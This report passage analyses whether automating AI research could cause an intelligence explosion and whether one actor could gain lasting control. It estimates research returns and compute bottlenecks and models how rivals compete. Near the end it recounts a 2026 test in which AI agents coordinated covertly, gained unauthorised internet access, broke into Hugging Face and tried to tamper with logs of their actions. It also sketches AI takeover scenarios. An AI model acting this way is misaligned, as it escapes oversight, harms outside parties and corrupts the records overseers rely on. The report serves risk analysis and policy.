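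In 1960 the most useful number for judging the population forecast was how many children women chose to have as their countries grew richer. The formula left this number out, but growth could follow its curve only while extra output led to extra people. In AI the corresponding number is how much each improvement speeds up the research that produces the next one.

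## Is the feedback strong enough today?

Nobody has yet directly measured how much one improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next. Researchers instead estimate it by asking how much progress past research effort produced, whether that progress needed more computing power as well as more people, and how much today's AI systems add to the effort. The best-known calculation puts the current feedback below the threshold for runaway growth, but the inputs are so uncertain that other reasonable values put it above.

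### Returns to research

With full automation and fixed computing power, AI progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above 1. When a field has advanced at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of its output divided by the growth rate of its research effort. Thorstad used chip figures from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In those figures, 21 doublings of capacity took a little over four doublings of research effort, so r is about 5.

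Alan Chan and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom measured effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. AI would supply labour, and the returns to labour alone are lower. Returns can also be as low as the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the US economy, so AI needs its own estimate.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a separate estimate for each of three subfields of AI. They approximated research effort by the number of published papers and measured output using estimates of how quickly algorithms had become more efficient. Tadepalli compares their results with his own and with earlier ones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied chess programs in 2024, and two Forethought reports from 2025 cover AI software more generally: *Will AI R&D Automation Cause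 a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden. The ranges in the table have different confidence levels.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
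| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research that improved language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count that included more academic research would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r.

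Their other method puts r just below 1. It uses OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Over that period, the company's computing power grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew at 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r was about 0.96. The two researchers' estimate of r for language models is therefore either 1.89 or 0.96, depending on what they count as effort.

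### A tenfold pace in eighteen months

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates still held after full automation. They average the estimates for the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

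In hyperbolic growth, the pace is inversely proportional to the time left before the equation reaches infinity, so when the pace has risen tenfold, nine-tenths of the time has gone. Efficiency has then risen less than 400-fold, but the equation reaches infinity only two months later. Chan and colleagues don't expect the equation to hold that far. It leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits.

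The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when AI first replaces the staff. That jump could be large. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and Chan and colleagues estimate that an AI system would use between 50,000 and 5 million tokens to do a researcher's daily work. OpenAI could then run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's.

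A λ of 1.40 is a problem, however, because λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's equation. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth rates like OpenAI's determine only the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold pace takes nearly two years to arrive with a λ of 1 and more than two and a half years with a λ of 0.7.

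### Progress that needed bigger computers

All of these estimates come from years in which companies kept buying more chips. Some algorithms, such as the Transformer, are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. A company whose computing power had stopped growing might therefore find improvements more slowly than these estimates suggest.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The other changes multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6 over the eleven years, a continuously compounded rate of 0.09 a year. If research staff grew at 0.86 a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, r would be about 0.1.

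Another study by Gundlach's group measured how quickly the computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions had fallen. After allowing for better hardware, the rate was 1.17 a year, which gives an r of about 1.4. Tadepalli prefers this kind of measure because reducing the computation needed to run a model directly increases the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support. But this estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period, so he pools it with three others. The pooled rate is 0.92 a year, which gives his r of 1.07. If the pooled rate were about 7 per cent lower, r would fall below 1.

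The speed of efficiency progress affects his result more than any other input. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest progress end in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the results on scale may be too pessimistic. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have the chips for them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

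### Whether chips limit the experiments

AI research requires experiments that run on chips. If AI supplied any number of researchers but the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thought could replace extra experiments. This is another elasticity of substitution, between research labour and the computing power for experiments.

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips, and growth runs away if r is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, extra researchers count only in proportion to labour's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill put that share at one-third, so runaway growth would require r to be above 3. All of their central estimates fall short of that, and only the top of the range for language models reaches it. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of experiments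 eventually stops any acceleration, unless ideas get easier to find as they accumulate.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies' purchases changed with prices. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and computing power are easy to swap, companies should buy much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

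Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning how many times a company's research chips could repeat a training run as large as its main ones. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can lead to both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price of computation halves, wages stay the same, and a company buys six times as much computing power per researcher. The company seems to have responded strongly to the lower price, with an elasticity of ln 6/ln 2, or 2.58. But suppose its main training runs have also become six times as large. A near-frontier experiment now costs three times as much as before, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher. It has behaved as if nothing could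 replace those experiments, so the elasticity is zero.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. The first version's result also depends on how they calculate the price of computation. With another method, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

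The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, whatever happened to prices, which partly builds in the answer. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

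An elasticity below 1 can still allow a great deal of acceleration. With a value of about 0.83, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power have equal weight and σ is the elasticity, the most that extra labour can do is multiply research effort by

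2^(σ/(1 − σ))

That is 2 for an elasticity of 0.5, 32 for 0.83 and 512 for 0.9. So small differences in elasticity just below 1 separate a modest speed-up from one that would overwhelm most institutions, and Whitfill and Wu's data are far too rough to distinguish the two cases.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute an experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they have to test each idea at the scale of the latest model, because a company will presumably train that model on as many chips as it can spare. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs to large ones with some success, but it is unclear how far that would work for new kinds of algorithm.

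### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues put the pieces together in September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its training computation, or the efficiency of its algorithms, rises by a factor of about 2.7. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and chips, so r is taken to be about 1. For the feedback to be strong enough, one more point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

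To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the older model, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point, which puts the feedback loop at a little under 0.6 of its threshold.

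Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient. The next model gains about 7 points, which makes research 1.9 times as productive. But with r at 1, tripling efficiency again in the same time takes three times the research effort, so progress slows unless people make up the difference by hiring staff and buying chips. For AI to supply all the extra effort, those 16 points would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

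The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from a survey of the developer's own staff about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not one of the two models compared. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

The rate of algorithmic progress is nearly as uncertain. The table shows the loop's strength as a share of its threshold for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research inputs triple each year.

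| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Loop if staff are twice as productive | Loop if staff are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
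| All stages, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

If we use the highest estimate of progress and the fourfold gain, the loop has already passed its threshold. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models, 1.89, would also put it just over, at 1.06. The claim that AI is not yet accelerating itself therefore depends on r being close to 1 as well as on the survey.

Research also takes chips, however, so making engineers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. If labour counts for a third of the effort, making engineers four times as productive raises the total by only about 60 per cent. That is 3 per cent a point, or about a fifth of the threshold.

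Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate e that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. One more index point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers, and e is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running them. That share would have to be at least half for e to reach 15 per cent, and at least 29 per cent even for the 9 per cent estimate. No company publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, so this method suggests that the survey overstates the gain. However, the range of 15 to 30 per cent relies on work from 2023, and today's models may benefit more from an extra point.

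The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, but whether the loop passes its threshold depends on the gain from the next point. Suppose the first 8 points made staff 1.4 times as productive and the next 8 multiplied their productivity by a further 2.8. Productivity would still have risen fourfold in total, but the recent gain would be 13 per cent a point, which would put the loop at 0.84. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, as it would if AI took over more of the work with each new model. Even if the loop passed its threshold, the result might be only a temporary spurt of growth.

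### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on automation. It divided its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks, so nobody outside the company can check the result.

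If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast as before. AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, so the real gain is probably larger, but it would have to help a great deal with that work to make research four times as fast overall.

In the single-loop model, the threshold for partial automation is 1/r, which is 53 per cent with Ho and Whitfill's r for language models and 79 per cent with their r for computer vision. With the estimate from chess, even full automation would fall short of the threshold. The 26 per cent of work that AI completes under supervision is below all of these figures, though it is only a rough match for the share in the model. Its rapid rise is more striking than its level, but five months of data are too few to extrapolate from.

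OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but OpenAI did not say where it ended. If this much extra effort did not speed up progress, the measured returns to research would be lower. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing power out of their calculation because they don't know how much of total spending it represents.

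Other figures show AI doing well at some parts of research and badly at others. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold, but lines of code don't measure progress. When Anthropic compared models with human researchers on decisions about what a research project should do next, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, while models from 2025 had managed 50 per cent. Leading models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

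A test by METR suggests how quickly AI's contribution might run out. It had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first gains more cheaply, but further spending produced smaller and smaller gains, and their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the rest. The test covers one small model that people had already worked hard to optimise, and better agents would find more improvements, so the result shows the risk of extrapolating from early successes more than it measures the limit of AI's contribution.

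### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful number would be how fast frontier models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, after allowing for better chips. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his model explodes, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. AI companies could probably work it out from their own records. To estimate r, outsiders would also need to know how the companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures.

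To settle the dispute over experiments, which those percentages don't cover, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing the improvements they find. They would also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, near-frontier experiments matter less, and the case for Whitfill and Wu's second version is much weaker.

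Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff and the same chips, though the answers might not settle much. The table shows how much research effort would rise at different elasticities if computing power accounts for two-thirds of that effort today.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
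|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 20 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

No manager could reliably tell a gain of 20 per cent from one of 30 per cent. The differences become obvious only with a hundred times as many researchers, which is more than any company could hire. A company could run a hundred times as many AI agents, though, and Cunningham and colleagues mention experiments with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for those with people. The results would apply only to work the agents can already do.

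A randomised trial could replace the survey of Anthropic's staff. A company could give similar teams models that differ by a few index points and compare how much each team's research improves the next model. A gain of 15 per cent per point would put the loop at its threshold if r is 1, and 8 per cent would be enough if r is 1.9.

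## When a final acceleration would give one actor lasting control

AI could speed up its own development and still leave power about as widely spread as before. Whether one company, country or AI system ended up in charge would depend on how far the leader pulled away and what its rivals did in the meantime. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to put one actor in charge a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, which requires an actor's technological and other advantages to be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such a lead could still be temporary, so it would not be enough for lasting control.

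### Two rivals on the same curve

Suppose two rivals have no contact and the capability of each, A, grows according to dA/dt = A², with one starting at 1 and the other at 0.9. At time t the leader has reached 1/(1 − t) and the follower 0.9/(1 − 0.9t). The leader is at 100 and the follower at 8.3 when t = 0.99, and they are at 1,000 and 8.9 when t = 0.999. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would always be 1.11 times as capable as the follower. Forethought applies the same hyperbola to national economies, but the figures here and the variations on them are this report's own illustrations.

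The follower reaches every level 0.11 units of time after the leader, but the leader gains more and more capability in that time. When the leader is at level L, it is 1 + L/9 times as capable as the follower. This makes it twice as capable at level 9 and 112 times as capable at level 1,000.

With a lower exponent, the gap opens much later. If p is 1.2, the leader's capability has to grow about 17,000-fold before it is twice the follower's.

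If neither rival's growth rate can rise above 10 per unit of time, perhaps because of a minimum generation time, the leader reaches this cap at t = 0.9 and the follower reaches it about 0.111 later. From then on, both grow exponentially at the same rate, so their ratio stays at e^(10 × 0.111), or about 3. With a cap of 100, the ratio would stay at about 67,000.

The outcome is different if neither rival's capability can exceed 1,000. The leader reaches that ceiling at t = 0.999, when it is 112 times as capable as the follower. By t = 1.11, the follower has reached it too, and the lead is gone. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's in each case.

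| Time | Equal exponentials | Hyperbolas with no limit | Growth rate capped at 10 | Capability capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.11 | 12 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 1.11 | 112 | 3.0 | 112 |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | no value | 3.0 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | no value | 3.0 | 1 |

Under a shared ceiling, then, the leader has only a short period in which to stop the follower from catching up. More generally, lasting control requires that:

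- the leader's gains stay private
- its lead lasts long enough to use
- its capability turns into military, economic or physical power
- its rivals can't combine against it or strike first
- it controls its own AI systems, unless the AI is itself the actor that takes control

### Secrecy and copying

Yudkowsky asks why the leading economy doesn't race ahead of the others, given that knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. In 2013, when he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. By contrast, the ancestors of humans pulled further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees.

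He thinks AI takeoff could be local or global. In a local takeoff, a few secretive projects write code too different to exchange, and one of them gets far ahead of the others. In a global takeoff, AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements, and an inventor earns more by selling an improvement than by keeping it.

The global version is close to Hanson's view. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the local scenario, which he doubts, where a small team with few resources makes one big innovation in AI software. Hanson objects that a system needs a great many separate improvements to be good at many tasks, and that a small project would be unlikely to make them faster than the rest of the world. A project that kept its discoveries secret would also lose the income from selling them.

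Yudkowsky concedes that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code. He still leans towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expects the returns to self-improvement to be very large.

The two-rival example can show how much leakage it takes to close the gap. Suppose that a share s of each rival's gains also reaches the other. With F for the follower's level,

dL/dt = L² + sF²

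dF/dt = F² + sL²

If s is above one-third, the follower catches up with the leader as both approach infinity. If s is 10 per cent, the leader ends up about nine times as capable as the follower, and if s is 1 per cent, about a hundred times. The one-third threshold applies only to p = 2 and assumes that the follower can use everything it receives. But it suggests that a leader can pull far ahead even if its secrecy is imperfect, and that a follower can keep up without copying everything.

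Sharing also speeds up both rivals. If each received all of the other's gains, both would reach infinity at about t = 0.53, while the leader alone would take until t = 1. A leader that chooses secrecy therefore accepts slower progress to get further ahead of its rival.

Forethought thinks the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest is that other countries could copy its technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a chart of how performance rose with computing power, and the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own on its output, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to copy it.

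There is also a commercial reason to expect copying. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American company would profit by having its AI direct workers in, say, Germany, and the new machines would then be there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales its own companies wanted to make, and Chinese companies might take the business instead. Forethought thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

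### How much a head start is worth

Yudkowsky imagines a leader whose nearest competitor is seven days behind. If progress speeds up enough near the end, seven days puts the leading AI far enough ahead to shut down or restrict its rivals. He also gives an example he calls too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds and no one else is likely to find the trick in that time.

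Whether a seven-day lead is enough depends on the doubling time. If capability doubles every week, the leader is twice as capable as a rival seven days behind. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. It also reports that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. By that measure, the leaders are ahead by a factor of about 2.5. If AI made research ten times as fast and the delay stayed at four months, their lead would grow to a factor of about 10,000. If copying also became ten times as fast, the lead would stay at about 2.5.

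A leader's advantage grows only if research speeds up more than copying does. That is plausible where copying also requires chips and factories, which better AI can't produce immediately. It is less plausible where a competitor can understand the idea from a published chart.

### A field that accelerates together

Burtsev extends his reproduction number for research from one developer to several. Each developer has a number for how strongly its own improvements feed back into its research, and another for how strongly it benefits from the improvements of each developer it learns from. The field as a whole amplifies improvements if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers is above 1.

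Suppose three laboratories each have a number of 0.6 for their own improvements and 0.25 for what they learn from each of the other two. No laboratory passes the threshold alone, but together they reach 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so the effect of an improvement grows as it passes among them. If they all stopped sharing, each would fall back to 0.6 and the effect would fade. A laboratory in this position therefore can't keep its work completely secret and still have a runaway loop. A regulator who tested each laboratory separately would find all three below the threshold and miss that together they were above it.

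Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising AI development. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, an open ecosystem shares a lot, and no member reaches the threshold alone. In the third, rival blocs of countries spend more on research but learn from one another more slowly. The times are for the first actor to reach each level.

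| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In Burtsev's model, the open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest and with the least research effort, while the capability gap between closed laboratories gradually widens. Burtsev chose the strength of every link to illustrate the mechanisms, so the ranking isn't a forecast. But the result does separate two dangers that people often treat as one, because openness may prevent one laboratory from dominating and still speed up the whole field, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

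### Early winners in chemistry

Hyperbolic growth can also protect whoever is already ahead. Eigen and Schuster (1977) developed the theory of the hypercycle in *A principle of natural self-organization*. A hypercycle is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each kind helps the next copy itself. The more of these molecules there are, the more help each one gets, so a hypercycle with enough raw material grows hyperbolically. In their theory, the hypercycle that wins the early competition is very hard to replace.

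*Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* (Mariano and Fontanari, 2024) gives equations for two types of replicator competing within a population of fixed size. Each type copies itself at a rate equal to its efficiency times its share of the population. Suppose the established type has an efficiency of 1 and a newcomer has 10. With 5 per cent of the population, the newcomer copies itself at a rate of 0.5 and the established type at 0.95, so the newcomer dies out. It can take over only if it starts with more than 1/11 (about 9 per cent) of the population.

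Among exponential replicators, unlike hyperbolic ones, a newcomer that copies itself even slightly faster will take over a very large population from any starting share. *Hypercycle*, a review of the theory, attributes life's single genetic code to selection that happens only once, as it does under hyperbolic growth.

AI companies resemble these molecules when they compete for a fixed supply of chips or customers. A large company with mediocre methods could then keep out a small one with much better methods. The comparison fails if the methods leak. Mariano and Fontanari note that if a helpful enzyme benefits every replicator in a well-mixed population equally, replicators that don't make it will outcompete those that do. An early lead in AI is likewise secure only if the leader keeps most of the benefit of its discoveries.

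### Turning capability into power

Forethought examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Trade among other countries makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the countries producing the rest traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

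A single country might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Even a bloc with more than half of world output would have to grow enormously before it dominated. If growth follows the equation with p = 2 and the bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output, its output must rise about 200-fold to reach 99 per cent of the total. With Roodman's exponent of about 1.55 for world output, it must rise about a thousandfold.

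No country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on companies in many countries, so a bloc that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate some steps from scratch. Forethought imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, and argues that a country whose economy doubled every year, or even every week, would soon recover. That seems too optimistic for a country that cuts its ties early. It would lack the chips it needed to speed up, so the fast growth that should make up for the lost output might not arrive. A gradual separation would reduce output less, but would also give rivals longer to react.

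The obstacle for a single company is how fast it can accumulate physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If that capital doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. But Forethought estimates that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, so the company would need nearly nine years. A later note in the essay corrects the comparison, which should be with AI after a software intelligence explosion, when physical growth might be faster. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the rest of the world, because the government would also have strong reasons to step in.

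Military power might need less capital. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Attacking computer networks requires few new factories, so a lead in AI would probably turn into power soonest there. But the same acceleration could help defenders, and Chan and colleagues allow that it might increase stability in areas where defence has the advantage.

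They worry more broadly about the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, which work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A group with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a ruler could use AI to automate the work of the state, and so depend less on the cooperation of officials and soldiers.

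Automation of this kind would also make it easier to keep technology from spreading. Forethought thinks that if a small group seized power in the United States and obedient AI systems ran the government and the wider economy, the group could block trade that an elected government would find hard to stop. The loss of checks on power within a country could therefore come first and make its dominance over other countries more likely.

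### What rivals could do first

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a common reason not to worry, which is that progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, and that coalitions will offset any advantage the frontrunner gains. The two-rival example supports the claim in its title in one respect, since both curves are smooth and the leader still ends up 112 times as capable as its rival.

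Coalitions would have to form early. Suppose the leader starts with a capability of 1 and faces nine followers at 0.9 each. If the nine stay separate, the leader becomes more capable than all of them together at about t = 0.986. If they combine into one project at the start, their joint capability of 8.1 reaches infinity at t = 0.12, long before the leader's does. Real rivals would duplicate work and withhold secrets, so they would gain far less from combining. But the example shows that feedback strong enough to favour the leader would also favour any group that became larger than the leader.

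A winning coalition might then split. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them join forces and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. But a common ideology could hold a coalition together, and within a single country, the government can stop regions from breaking away.

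Rivals could also attack the leader's programme. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push states to take or threaten pre-emptive action. In the two-rival example, the leader is only about twice as capable as the follower at t = 0.9, when a strike might still succeed, but twelve times as capable at t = 0.99. However, the earlier the follower acts, the less evidence it has that the leader's growth is hyperbolic, so it might attack because of an acceleration that was about to end anyway.

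To reduce this risk, Chan and colleagues want countries to share information about incidents, agree on how to report early signs of an intelligence explosion, and study how to verify limits on AI. They also suggest that governments say in advance whether and how they would deter another country from greatly expanding automated AI research. This might prevent miscalculation, though a clear threat could encourage a country that is ahead to hide its progress.

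### Who would be in control

A company or government can't use a lead in AI unless it controls the systems that give it the lead. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues recount how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident shows that one of the leading developers couldn't keep its own systems within their instructions, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted power.

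Faster self-improvement would probably make AI harder to control. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose chances to notice faults and the expertise to correct them. A misaligned system, whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could also pass its faults on to its successors. Yudkowsky notes that a careful project would fall behind a less careful one because it would have to check each change before letting its AI make it. A close race would therefore favor actors who are less likely to control the AI they build.

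In his local scenario, the AI itself shuts down its competitors. If its developers had lost control by then, the AI would hold lasting power, and it would matter little which company or country had led the race.

Spreading the technology widely wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Yudkowsky observes that AI systems could trade improvements with each other and leave people out, because nobody can copy a new algorithm into a human brain. Even if no single AI dominated, people could still lose control to AI systems as a group unless they directed the systems that copy the improvements.

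### What "unbounded" can mean

In a growth equation, an unbounded quantity is one that passes every finite level. Unbounded power is power that nobody else can restrain, so an actor could have it with finite capability if its rivals were much less capable.

A leader near the limits of technology might still lose its lead. Forethought describes a country that has reached 90 per cent of world output through superior technology. Once it runs out of improvements, the others catch up. But if the leader has already claimed the resources of the solar system, the others can copy its technology and still lack the energy to match its output. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the leader would have far more energy than they did. It is uncertain whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources, since other countries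 would see how much they could lose.

These resources are vast but finite. A billionfold increase in energy is about 30 doublings, so an economy that started by using all the sunlight reaching the Earth and doubled its energy use every year would need the Sun's entire output after about 30 years.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. A civilisation that expanded in every direction at nearly that speed would occupy a sphere whose volume grew with the cube of time. The volume would take another 260 years to double after the first 1,000 years, and another 2,600 years to double after the first 10,000. Its resources might keep growing for a very long time, but more slowly than any exponential.

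Yudkowsky cautions that today's physics may be incomplete, and that a superintelligence would look for laws people don't know about. He still doubts that faster-than-light travel is possible, partly because such travel would make the absence of visible alien civilisations even harder to explain.

The speed of light also limits how closely one actor could control distant territory. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a ruler on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply. Lasting control over that distance would depend on local AI systems keeping the same goals without supervision.
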